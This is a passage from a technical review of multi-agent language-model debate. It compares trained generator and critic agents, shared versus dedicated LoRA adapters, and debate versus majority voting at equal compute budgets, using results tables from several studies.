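| Six separately trained adapters | 36.7 | 41.9 | 5.2 |
| STILL-3 retrained with one adapter | 36.3 | 41.3 | 5.0 |
| DeepScaleR retrained with one adapter | 36.9 | 40.5 | 3.6 |
| Original DeepScaleR, fully trained | 39.3 | 44.3 | 5.0 |

Removing the second debate round lowers the trained system's score by 5.2 points, by far the largest effect in the ablations. But the untrained model already gains 3.8 points from that round. Training added about 0.6 points to the score of the first answers and 1.4 points to the gain from the second round.

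It is also unclear whether critics need special training to get that benefit. The original DeepScaleR and the retrained STILL-3 both gained 5.0 points from revision without being trained as critics. The retrained STILL-3 is an especially useful comparison because MADA-RL apparently took its training problems from the STILL-3 dataset. One adapter used for every agent scored 0.6 points lower than six specialised adapters, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). The original DeepScaleR, with all its weights trained on much more data, scored 2.4 points higher than the six specialised adapters.

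The best evidence for trained critics is how often they correct the generators. MADA-RL's critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of questions, compared with 16.9% to 19.3% for the other models. These differences are partly due to the generators. DeepScaleR had the lowest rate, but its first answers were among the best, which left fewer mistakes to correct. After a rough adjustment for this, MADA-RL still ranks first, with about 31 corrections per 100 wrong first answers, against 28 to 30 for the others. The lead is small, and the rate doesn't count cases where critics changed right answers to wrong ones.

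#### One checkpoint for each role

Pulici and colleagues also tested the system with two sets of trained weights, one shared by the three generators and one by the three critics. It scored 41.3%, 0.6 points below the version with six sets (p = 0.17), so most of the gain over the untrained model remained when the copies within each role were identical. The original ablations never combined a shared generator with trained critics, and this test comes close to that experiment.

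The comparison has two weaknesses, which bias the result in opposite directions. First, each shared checkpoint trained on only 7,500 problems, while the three generators trained on 22,500 in total, as did the three critics. A shared generator trained on all the problems would probably have done better, so the 0.6-point difference may overstate the value of separate copies.

However, the score is the average accuracy of the three critics, not the accuracy of a vote among them. Unlike a vote, an average doesn't depend on whether the critics fail on the same questions. The test could therefore detect a benefit from giving critics more varied answers to read, but not the benefit of having critics that make different mistakes.

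A single generator with a single critic scored 39.3%, and two of each scored 41.0%. The same scoring rule, averaging, doesn't reward extra voters, so the larger teams must have done better because each critic had more answers to read. A third debate round raised the full team's score to 43.3%, a larger gain than the difference between shared and separate copies.

### One model for each role

#### An actor and a critic that only comments

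Some systems have only one model in each role. *ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024) trains a team of two, an actor and a critic. The actor writes the first answer and every revision, and the critic only comments on them. The actor's last revision is the team's answer, so there is no vote.

Their training data consists of pairs of responses, each with a better and a worse response. At each point in a discussion, they sampled one response with an ordinary prompt, one with the right answer given in the prompt, and one with a wrong answer given. They continued the discussion several times from each response to estimate how often it led to a right answer. If the ordinary response leads to a right answer 40% of the time and the response prompted with the right answer does so 80% of the time, the latter becomes the preferred response in a pair. A response steered towards a wrong answer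 can be the worse response in another pair. Preference training then makes the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

They trained the critic first, then trained the actor to work with it. They also paired each trained agent with an untrained partner. The table shows average accuracy over five sets of questions on reading comprehension, science, general knowledge and reasoning.

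| Base model | Untrained debate, four agents | Trained critic only | Trained actor only | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 75.1 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 79.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 70.0 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| Gemma-2, 2 billion | 70.6 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 72.7 |

Training one agent produced most of the gain. Training both added at most about a point over training only the agent that yielded the larger gain. Training sometimes lowered accuracy. Gemma-2's accuracy on MMLU fell from 57.8% in untrained debates to 51.0% with both agents trained.

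Estornell and colleagues found that untrained critics usually agreed too readily to change the actor's answers, while trained ones disagreed more often and gave more detailed feedback. This fits the original ablations, where trained critics seemed to matter more than separate generators. However, Estornell and colleagues never trained one model on both the actor's and the critic's data, so their results show that training for roles helps, but not that the roles need separate weights.

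#### A generator, a verifier and a refiner

MALT, by Motwani, also gives each role its own weights but divides the work into three steps. A generator writes an answer, a verifier criticises it, and a refiner uses both to write the final version. All three start from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model.

To collect training data, MALT samples three answers to each question, three critiques of each answer and three refinements of each critique, which makes 27 final answers per question. A refinement scores 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. Each critique scores the average of its refinements, and each first answer scores the average of its critiques. For example, if the refinements of an answer's three critiques are right three, two and zero times out of three, the critiques score 1, 0.67 and 0, and the first answer scores 0.56. Any score above 0.5 counts as good,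 so a wrong first answer can count as good if the later agents usually correct it.

Each model is first finetuned on its good outputs. The verifier and the refiner then also learn from pairs of good and bad outputs. The scores below are in percent.

| System | MATH | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model, one answer | 49.5 | 74.5 | 84.3 |
| Untrained debate, three agents, three rounds | 52.0 | 71.3 | 86.8 |
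| Untrained three-step system, vote over three runs | 53.5 | 79.0 | 87.0 |
| Same system, three models finetuned on good outputs only | 53.8 | 76.0 | 86.8 |
| MALT, one run | 52.3 | 77.5 | 83.5 |
| MALT, vote over three runs | 57.3 | 81.5 | 90.5 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to the original debate method, which also finetunes separate models on successful outputs. In this experiment, doing so did not improve accuracy. A single model finetuned on good answers, with a vote over three tries, did about as well (54.0%, 78.8% and 84.8%). Accuracy improved only when the verifier and refiner were also trained on failures. This suggests that the training signal mattered more than the use of separate models, although scores typically varied by two to four points between runs.

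MALT's advantage also depended on voting. On a single run, it did no better than the untrained three-step system, which Motwani attributes to occasional hallucinations that voting removes. All three roles benefited from training, since replacing any one of the trained models with an untrained one lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, by 2.0 to 3.0 points on MATH. As with the actor and critic, though, no version had one model learn all the roles.

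### Training one model on what a debate produces

If debate mainly supplies better training data, a single model could learn from that data and then answer alone. *Debate, Train, Evolve* tests this without an answer key. Agents debate until they agree or reach a limit of five revisions, and a majority vote settles any remaining disagreement. One model is then trained with GRPO, mostly to match the resulting answer, with smaller rewards for correct formatting and brevity. The trained model can rejoin the debates for another round of training.

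After one iteration, the six models tested gained an average of 8.9 points on GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K. Answering alone, they also scored an average of 2.4 points higher than debates among three untrained agents. On GSM8K, they gained an average of about 3 points, though one model got worse.

The experiments also compared this reinforcement learning with plain finetuning on the debates' answers. These are the results on GSM-Plus for three Qwen2.5 models.

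| Parameters | One untrained model | Untrained debate | One model finetuned on debate answers | One model trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 42.0 | 53.3 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| 3 billion | 61.8 | 68.0 | 58.3 | 69.5 |
| 7 billion | 68.6 | 74.2 | 67.9 | 74.7 |

Finetuning helped only the smallest model and left all three well below untrained debate. Samanta and colleagues had also found small and inconsistent gains when they finetuned one shared model on debate answers. A single finetuned model is therefore a weak baseline to compare separate copies against, and reinforcement learning on the same answers would be a stronger one.

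However, a second training iteration improved scores by at most 0.8 points, and larger models more often lost between 0.4 and 1.4. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 2.8 points on GSM-Plus. This matches the early peak that Subramaniam and colleagues reported for single-agent finetuning. Lowering the sampling temperature for the smallest model reduced both its decline and how far it moved from its previous version. The decline therefore depended partly on how much the model changed in each iteration, which can be controlled without adding more models.

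#### One model that answers and revises

Liu and colleagues introduced Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning in January 2026, along with their theorem on critique. This method trains a single model to take part in debates. The model writes eight answers to a question, the program selects two, and the model writes revised answers after reading both. Training rewards both correct first answers and correct revisions, so the same weights learn to generate and to criticise.

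One version picks the two answers at random. The other uses an example of the most common answer and one of the second most common, in random order so that the model can't learn to favour a position. The second version usually did better, probably because it makes the model choose between the two answers it is most likely to give.

The comparison model trained only on first answers. In debates among five copies of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version, it averaged 54.2% on four mathematics benchmarks with a vote over first answers and 53.6% after one revision. With self-debate training, the scores were 56.7% and 61.6%, a gain of 4.9 points from revision. Self-debate training also increased the gain from revision for Qwen3-4B, from 0.1 to 3.5 points, and for the older Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.8 to 1.7.

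After training on revisions, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on single answers rose from 52.7% to 56.3%, which suggests that learning to revise didn't interfere with answering alone. The self-debate model trained on extra samples for each question, which may explain part of that increase. Still, the result is strong evidence that one set of weights can learn both roles. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether two sets would have learned them better.

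### Direct comparisons of shared and dedicated weights

In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared shared and separate models in 36 settings. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, using reinforcement learning with known answers. Half of the runs shared one LoRA adapter across all roles, and the other half used a separate adapter for each role.

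In the setup closest to debate, three voters answer independently and an aggregator chooses among their answers or combines them. Both versions use copies of one model as the three voters, so the comparison tests the effect of using separate models for the two roles rather than for each voter. The table gives accuracy on mathematics at each run's best checkpoint. In the last row, one model was first trained to answer alone and then played both roles.

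| Training | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 31.2 | 53.0 |
| One adapter for both roles | 28.3 | 46.5 | 59.4 |
| One adapter for voters, another for the aggregator | 28.5 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| One model trained to answer alone | 32.1 | 50.2 | 71.0 |

Dedicated adapters were clearly better than a jointly trained shared one at the two larger model sizes. Across all settings, dedicated adapters learned faster in nearly every pair of runs and reached a higher peak in most. But training a single model to answer alone, then using it for both roles, worked about as well as or better than training dedicated adapters together.

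#### Why the shared adapter fell behind

Zeng and colleagues traced the shared adapter's weakness to the training objective, which averages over the tokens in each output. A 50-token decision therefore has as much weight as a 5,000-token solution, and each token in the decision counts a hundred times as much as one in the solution. The aggregator writes short outputs, so it had far more influence on the shared weights than expected from making one call in four. The voters, which do most of the mathematics, learned slowly.

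To check this, they repeated the 1.7-billion-parameter run on mathematics and weighted each role in proportion to the average length of its outputs. The shared adapter then learned almost as fast as the dedicated ones, and its peak differed from theirs by no more than noise. This was a single run, like every other in the study, but it suggests that the two roles were competing for influence over the updates, which reweighting can fix without a second adapter.

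In systems with several parallel agents, the accuracy of dedicated adapters on mathematics peaked and then fell at the two larger model sizes. The three voters each contributed a full batch of examples, so their adapter took three update steps for every one that the aggregator's took. When Zeng and colleagues merged those three steps into one, accuracy kept rising beyond the earlier peak.

The number of training steps may also have affected the original five-iteration experiment, where the single finetuned model possibly took about three times as many steps per iteration as each separate generator. Subramaniam and colleagues attributed the single model's early decline to a loss of diversity, but the merged-step experiment shows that taking fewer steps on the same data can by itself delay a decline. Their method used finetuning instead of reinforcement learning, so the number of steps may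 not have had the same effect, but they didn't rule out this simpler explanation.

#### When roles have to respond to each other

Dedicated adapters did best in a setup with one generator and one evaluator. The evaluator either accepts an answer or sends it back with criticism, and the generator gets up to three attempts on mathematics problems. On mathematics, this was the only setup in the study that consistently beat a single trained model playing both roles, and it did so at all three model sizes.

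The agents mostly learned to deal with a length limit. Answers could have at most 5,120 tokens, and the evaluator learned to send back those that the limit had cut off, while the generator learned to finish them on its next attempt. Letting the single model write one longer answer closed most of the gap at the two larger sizes. The two roles learned to cooperate in a way that one model trained alone did not, but this helped them work within the length limit much more than it helped them find mistakes in reasoning.

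#### Dedicated adapters that pull ahead late

The clearest evidence for separate weights comes from a task where the roles have less in common. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) trained one agent to search for documents and another to write an answer from them. The writer may decline to answer if the documents don't contain enough information.

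The two agents have separate rewards, so neither is penalized for the other's mistake. The searcher gets credit when it finds sufficient documents and the writer accepts them, even if the writer then answers wrongly. The writer gets credit for a right answer when the documents are sufficient, and for declining to answer when they aren't.

In the main experiments, one shared model played both roles. With Qwen3-8B, it answered an average of 47.2% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 45.6% for the best competing systems. Giving each role its own reward was therefore useful even when both roles used the same weights.

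Park and colleagues then compared one shared LoRA adapter with a dedicated adapter for each role. The shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but the dedicated ones overtook it, widened their lead and finished with better results overall. The proposed explanation is that the roles first benefit from what they have in common and later interfere with each other. One would expect this pattern if specialisation takes time to help, and the shared adapter would have looked better if training had stopped early.

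This is only one comparison, on one model. Two adapters may have an advantage simply because they contain more trainable weights than one. The roles in a mathematics debate may also interfere with each other less, because solving a problem and revising a solution are much more alike than searching for documents and writing an answer.

The best choice may vary by task. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) described a training system for games, planning, programming and mathematics that supports both shared and separate weights. In the programming setup, one agent writes code and the other writes tests for it. They concluded that whether the agents share weights should depend on the characteristics of the task.

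### Larger differences between copies

None of these direct comparisons gives several agents in the same role different weights. *Debate, Train, Evolve* provides some indirect evidence by mixing models from different families in untrained debates. When the models were about equally accurate alone, mixed teams beat teams of identical agents. When one model was much stronger, the debate's results stayed close to that model's own, with no gain from the weaker partner.

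Models from different families have different designs and original training data, so they probably share fewer mistakes than copies of one model trained on different thirds of a dataset. The small effect of separate copies in MADA-RL fits this explanation. Differences between agents in the same role may help a debate, but training copies of one model separately may not make them different enough.

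## Costs, and results when debate and voting get the same budget

Training six models and having them debate every question takes far more computation than training one model or taking a vote over a few samples. In the original experiments, the trained system made three times as many model calls per question as the plain vote it beat. Voting can become more accurate with more samples, so some of the trained system's lead might come from the extra computation alone. Later studies have tested this by giving debate and voting the same compute budget.

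### What the method costs

With three generators and three critics, each training iteration needs six finetuning runs, so five iterations need thirty, compared with five for single-agent finetuning. The difference in computation is less than sixfold because the single model trains on the pooled answers, which contain about as much text as the three generators' datasets combined. If the critics' datasets are about the same size as the generators', training the whole system takes roughly twice as much computation as training a single model.

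Answering one question takes nine model calls: three first answers, three summaries and three revisions. In general, N agents and M debate rounds need

N × (2M − 1)

calls, because every round after the first adds a summary and a revision for each agent. Five agents with two rounds need 15 calls, as do three agents with three rounds. Labelling the 500 training questions takes 4,500 calls per training iteration, or 22,500 over five.

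The table compares the full method with two that need fewer resources, for a base model with 8 billion parameters. The figures are based on two bytes per weight and the use of summaries in both debates.

| | Plain vote, three untrained copies | Debate, one finetuned model | Debate, separate generators and critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning runs over five iterations | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Calls per question | 3 | 9 | 9 |
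| Memory for the weights | 16 GB | 16 GB | 96 GB |

Separate training increases the cost of training and memory, while the extra calls come from debate.

Subramaniam and colleagues report using 120 to 240 GB of memory on four Nvidia H100 or four A100 GPUs. They put inference time at 12 to 24 hours in their discussion of limitations, but at 30 to 36 hours in their experimental details, which also list eight A100s and four H100s for finetuning. They don't explain the difference, but the figures may describe different jobs. To reduce these requirements, they suggest sharing weights between agents, storing the weights at lower precision, or training one model to reproduce the debate.

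LoRA adapters reduce the storage needed, but not the computation needed to answer a question. The six adapters that Pulici and colleagues trained have 110 million weights in total, about 6% as many as the base model, but their system still writes an average of 33,818 tokens per question over its six calls. DeepScaleR was more accurate when it played all six agents, and it wrote 25,522 tokens per question.

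### The missing vote

The original vote used three answers, but a fair comparison would give it as many as the debate's token budget allows. That number depends on whether one counts only the tokens the models write or also those they read. Suppose a question has 150 tokens, an answer 500 and a summary 200. The debate's nine calls then write 3,600 tokens, enough for about seven answers in a vote. But the summariser also reads the answers, and the critics read the question and the summaries. Counting all tokens read or written gives 8,100, enough for about twelve answers.

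More votes can make a majority much more accurate. In the earlier example of independent solvers who are each right 60% of the time, going from three votes to nine raises the majority's accuracy from 64.8% to 73.3%. Samples from one model would gain less, but three votes is the minimum for a majority to outvote a dissenter. The full method beat the three-answer vote by an average of 9.2 points on MATH, and a larger vote might have closed part of that gap.

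Two larger votes would have been especially useful. A vote with all its samples from the base model would test whether the whole procedure does better than just sampling more. A vote with three or four samples from each finetuned generator would test whether critics still help once the generators are trained. Comparing this second vote with an equally large one from a single finetuned model would also measure the benefit of separate generators, separately from any effect of the critics.

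Subramaniam and colleagues ran none of these tests. Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet claim their system outperforms a strong single model given the same amount of computation.

### Debate against voting in 23 models

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate and voting across 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. They ran more than 5,500 debates and control tests without training any model for debate. In the main comparison, three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers in total. The control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives average accuracy over the 23 models, with 100 questions per task.

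| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

On average, debate beat a single agent by 4.0 points and voting beat it by 4.4. Voting's 2.3-point lead over debate on CommonsenseQA (p = 0.011) is the only difference between the two methods that is unlikely to be due to chance. Debate's small lead on arithmetic comes from one model, Phi-4-mini, which scored 96% with debate and 67% with voting. Without that model, voting is slightly ahead.

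The single-agent scores may be too low for some models. Llama-3.2-3B answered 17% of the MMLU questions correctly, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Missing or unreadable answers, which counted as wrong, could explain this. If so, debate improves on a single agent by less than the table shows.

The models also wrote short biographies of 40 computer scientists, and other language models judged the claims in them against reference articles. Of the claims the judges could check, 54.6% were correct for a single agent, 55.6% for debate and 64.6% for nine independent biographies. Part of the last result comes from the scoring, which pooled claims from all nine independent biographies but from only three biographies for debate.

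#### Equal numbers of answers, unequal numbers of tokens

Debate and voting produced about the same amount of text in these tests, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents kept rereading the conversation. In each later round, an agent reads its whole conversation so far plus the two latest answers from the others. With a 150-token question and 500-token answers, that comes to 1,650 tokens in the second round.

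| Round | Tokens each agent reads | Tokens each agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 500 |
| 2 | 1,650 | 500 |
| 3 | 3,150 | 500 |

The three agents process 19,350 tokens, 3.3 times the 5,850 that nine independent answers take. The difference in running time is smaller because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. Ferreira and colleagues found that debates took 1.6 times as long as votes.

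Comparing debate and voting at the same number of answers therefore favours debate, but debate still did no better. If both had used the same total number of tokens instead, voting could have used about 30 answers.

#### Most of the gain comes from the first exchange

In a separate test with ten teams of different models, average accuracy was 84.6% for a vote over the first answers and 87.2% after one exchange. It then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% through the fifth round. The agents corrected one another, overturning 63.7% of the wrong first-round majorities in mixed teams, compared with 42.9% in teams of identical models. However, a vote over more answers also corrects many of the mistakes made by a vote over fewer.

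This result suggests that three rounds use debate's budget inefficiently, since two rounds would have been almost as accurate with six answers instead of nine. A two-round debate is also closer to the method of Subramaniam and colleagues. The fairest control for it would be a vote over six answers, but Ferreira and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

#### Personas and temperatures

Ferreira and colleagues also tried to make the agents more diverse. In one test, they varied the temperature between 0.5 and 1.0 across the answers in a vote. Average accuracy changed by no more than 0.4 points, well within the range expected by chance.

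In another, they gave each debating agent a persona, such as a Zen master or a Soviet-era bureaucrat. To measure how much a team's personas differed, they embedded each description with the debating model and calculated the determinant of the matrix of their cosine similarities. For two personas with similarity s, this score is 1 − s², so a pair with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.19 and one with 0.5 scores 0.75.

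For each model, they built eleven teams of three, from the most similar personas to the most different. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with debate without personas.

| Task | Most similar personas | Most different personas |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| MMLU | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −7.3 | −4.4 |

Giving agents personas lowered accuracy, but dissimilar personas lowered it less than similar ones. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that playing any persona uses capacity that a small model needs for the question. However, greater differences between personas didn't make agents disagree more often in the first round. The experiment therefore varied the prompts without varying the final answers much, so it is little evidence about the diversity that separate training is supposed to provide.

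#### Teams of different models

Mixing base models is a better test, because different models are likely to make different mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers, three from each member. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second set of questions, debate scored 0.93 points lower than the vote.

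Some results favoured debate. Teams of only strong models scored 0.44 points higher with debate than with voting. In one set of five-agent teams, which used four different models and included the weakest twice, debate scored 2.80 points higher than voting on MMLU but 1.25 points lower on GSM8K. With so many comparisons, a few differences like these could arise by chance.

Using different models still improved results, but voting was enough to get that benefit without debate. In 19 cases, a debate among weak or middling models beat the team's best member by at least 10 points. Ferreira and colleagues chose these cases because debate did well in them, yet the average gain was 13.5 points for debate and 16.4 for voting.

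#### Length limits that distort the comparison

The first results understated how well debate performed. Five of the models wrote such long reasoning that the debate nearly filled their context window, the limited amount of text a model can handle at once, and left no room for a final answer. The scoring program counted these empty answers as wrong. When Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected tests with a window of about 131,000 tokens, debate trailed a vote with the same spread of temperatures by 0.06 points instead of 1.84.

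A different limit had the opposite effect on GPQA. A software setting restricted eight of the models to 4,096 tokens of reasoning per answer, and many independent answers ended before reaching a conclusion. Debating agents could recover by using another agent's answer in a later round. Debate led by 3.2 points under this limit, but after the setting was corrected it trailed by 0.6, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

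The corrected GPQA debates typically generated only about 60% as many tokens as the votes, because agents reached conclusions sooner after reading one another's answers. Debate can therefore reduce the number of tokens generated on hard questions, but agents still have to read a lot. Some third-round prompts were longer than 100,000 tokens.

Length limits or unreadable answers may also have distorted scores on the other tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen3.5-27B scored 78% alone, 70% in the vote and 53% in debate. Qwen3.5-9B scored 72%, 61% and 76%. A nine-answer vote should rarely score 11 points below a single answer, as it did for Qwen3.5-9B. The errors go in both directions, and the average over 23 models is more reliable than any single model's result.

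### A comparison that favours debate

Zhao and colleagues also compared debate with voting at a roughly equal budget. They compared the majority answer after three rounds of revision, when four agents had written 16 answers in total, with a vote over 20 answers. Their average covers eight sets of questions: AMC problems, MATH-500 problems, GPQA, and five academic subjects from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, with 60 questions per subject.

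Ordinary debate beat voting on this average for both models, by 3.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.9 for OLMo3-7B. But the average gives a 60-question subject as much weight as the 739 AMC problems. The table therefore also shows scores that weight all 1,685 questions equally, calculated from the published percentages. The last two rows use slightly altered copies of the model.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, average of eight sets | Qwen3-4B, all questions | OLMo3-7B, average of eight sets | OLMo3-7B, all questions |
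|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 20 answers | 71.6 | 78.6 | 58.2 | 70.3 |
| Ordinary debate | 74.8 | 80.6 | 60.1 | 70.7 |
| Debate, copies selected without known answers | 76.2 | 80.8 | 61.5 | 69.7 |
| Debate, copies selected with known answers | 77.0 | 81.1 | 62.6 | 70.4 |

Counted this way, ordinary debate answers 33 more questions correctly than the vote with Qwen and 8 more with OLMo. The evidence for Qwen is stronger, but 12 of the 33 questions come from one subject, listed as "Moral". Debate scored 50% on that subject and the vote 30%, which accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points by which debate led in the original average.

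The moral questions are also a weak basis for the comparison because debate's score on them rose from 50% to an average of 67.7% when Zhao and colleagues repeated ordinary debate with five random seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was only 1.5 points, too small for ordinary sampling variation to explain the gap, so some other setting probably differed. They didn't repeat the vote, so it is unclear whether its score would have risen too.

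#### Randomly altered copies

In these equal-budget tests, the altered copies are the closest thing to separately trained generators. Zhao and colleagues made them by adding a small random number to every weight in a model. They created 500 copies of Qwen and 300 of OLMo, had each copy answer a set of practice questions, and selected four to debate.

Copies with the best individual scores may all solve the same questions. Suppose copy A solves questions 1 to 8 out of 10, copy B solves 1 to 7, and copy C solves only 5, 6, 9 and 10. A and B are the two most accurate copies, but together they miss questions 9 and 10, while A and C together solve all ten. Zhao and colleagues used questions with known answers to choose a team of copies. They started with the best copy and repeatedly added the one that solved the most questions the team had missed.

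The other method doesn't need known answers. It scores a copy's answer by the share of all the copies that gave the same answer, and gives the team its best member's score on each question. If 70% of the copies answer $96, 20% answer $100 and 10% answer $64, a team with at least one $96 scores 0.7, whatever its other members answer. The method therefore searches for teams that give the most common answer to as many questions as possible. Like a majority vote, it can favour a common wrong answer.

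All debates in the five repeated runs used the same sampling settings. Compared with ordinary debate, the selected copies raised the average over the eight sets by 1.1 to 1.5 points for Qwen and 1.0 to 2.0 for OLMo. If every question counts equally, the gains are 0.3 to 0.7 points. Random weight changes can apparently make copies usefully different, but the effect is small.

In another test, on 300 MMLU-Redux questions, Zhao and colleagues recorded each copy's internal state after 64 tokens of reasoning and chose four copies with different kinds of state. Over ten runs, these four averaged 77.0% after debate, compared with 75.4% for the four most accurate copies. This is some evidence that differences in reasoning can help even when the selection ignores final answers.

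The equal budget leaves out the computation used to choose the copies, which is large. For Qwen, testing 500 copies on 200 practice questions required 100,000 answers and took between 27 and 110 GPU-hours per dataset. Choosing copies might take much less computation in practice, because a pool of 50 copies gave almost the same coverage as one of 500, and teams selected on AMC problems also worked on MMLU-Redux.

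### Why the two studies may disagree

The two studies' findings conflict less than their headline results suggest. Both tested OLMo3-7B. Ferreira and colleagues found that debate and voting tied on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and that voting led by one question in a hundred on GSM8K. In the other study, debate led by 8 questions out of 1,685 with the same model. The clearest difference between debate and voting was for Qwen3-4B, which Ferreira and colleagues didn't test. Some models may be better than others at judging the answers they read.

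Limits on answer length could also explain much of the gap. Zhao and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens per answer on AMC and MATH-500, but only 4,096 on GPQA and MMLU-Redux. The next table shows how many more questions debate answered correctly than voting did.

| | Limit | Qwen3-4B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 8,192 tokens | +11 | −5 |
| MATH-500 | 8,192 tokens | −2 | −9 |
| GPQA | 4,096 tokens | +11 | +13 |
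| MMLU-Redux | 4,096 tokens | +13 | +9 |

Over both models, debate trailed by 5 questions under the longer limit and led by 46 under the shorter one. On GPQA, its leads of 3.2 and 3.8 points are about as large as the lead that disappeared when Ferreira and colleagues removed their own 4,096-token limit. The same error may explain Zhao's results, although neither study tested this. Debate may also have a real advantage on GPQA and MMLU-Redux, because the models disagreed more there than on the mathematics problems, which gave debate more correct minority answers to recover. Repeating both tests with a longer limit would show which explanation is right.

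Prompt wording is a less likely cause. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to verify their answers against other agents' answers, whereas Ferreira and colleagues used the original debate prompt. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their prompt with an ordinary one, average accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points.

### Better starting answers and stated confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sample more answers than they need, then start the debate with the subset that contains the most distinct final answers. They report that this method and a second one, in which agents share their confidence, consistently beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of questions.

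Starting with distinct answers makes it more likely that the right one is among them. If each sample has a 20% chance of being right, at least one of three independent samples is right 49% of the time, and at least one of ten 89% of the time. If one of the ten samples is right, selection keeps that answer as long as the ten contain no more than three distinct answers.

However, selection also removes information about how many samples gave each answer. If ten samples for the discounted shirt include six answers of $96, three of $100 and one of $64, a debate that starts with one of each gives the correct $100 an equal chance. But if six of ten samples for the pencil question give the correct answer of 12, starting with one of each answer discards a correct majority. Zhu and colleagues prove that selection helps if debate never becomes less likely to succeed as the number of distinct starting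 answers rises. That condition requires agents that can recognise the right answer without counting votes. A vote with the same budget should also include the samples that selection discards.

Their second method provides agents with more to go on than the number of votes. Each agent states its confidence from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning teaches it to make that number accurate. If w is the confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward for confidence is proportional to

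ln(w) for a right answer and ln(1 − w) for a wrong one.

An agent that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of −0.67 if it states a confidence of 0.6 and −0.98 if it states 0.9, so overconfidence lowers its reward. A further reward for correct answers trains the agents to use one another's confidence when they revise their answers.

In the shirt example, two agents might answer $96 with a confidence of 4 each, and a third might answer $100 with a confidence of 9. If agents weighted each answer by its confidence, $100 would win 9 to 8. Such weighting could move a debate towards the right answer on average, which cannot happen in the martingale model when every answer has equal weight. The method needs known answers for training, and it fails if agents are confident in the same mistake.

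Agents could also pass on less text. Zhu and colleagues describe an earlier method by Estornell and Liu (2024) that removes redundant answers during a debate. Filtering out answers that agree with an agent's own would reduce the rereading that makes debate use so much compute. In Zhao and colleagues' debates, all four agents gave the same first answer to about 66% of questions, so there would often be nothing to pass on. But an agent would no longer know how many others agreed with it, and a group that was unanimously wrong would have no reason to reconsider.

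### Separately finetuned agents remain untested

None of these equal-budget comparisons includes separately finetuned generators and critics. Ferreira and colleagues partly acknowledge this gap by naming "fine-tuned styles" as a possible source of diversity that prompts can't provide. Zhao and colleagues changed the weights at random instead of training them, and Zhu and colleagues used the same weights for all agents.

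The results with mixed teams suggest that a vote over many answers from the separately trained generators would be the hardest control for debate to beat. If separate training helps mainly by making the generators fail on different questions, this vote would get most of the benefit without any critics. To beat the vote, debate would have to recover correct answers that only a minority of the generators gave.
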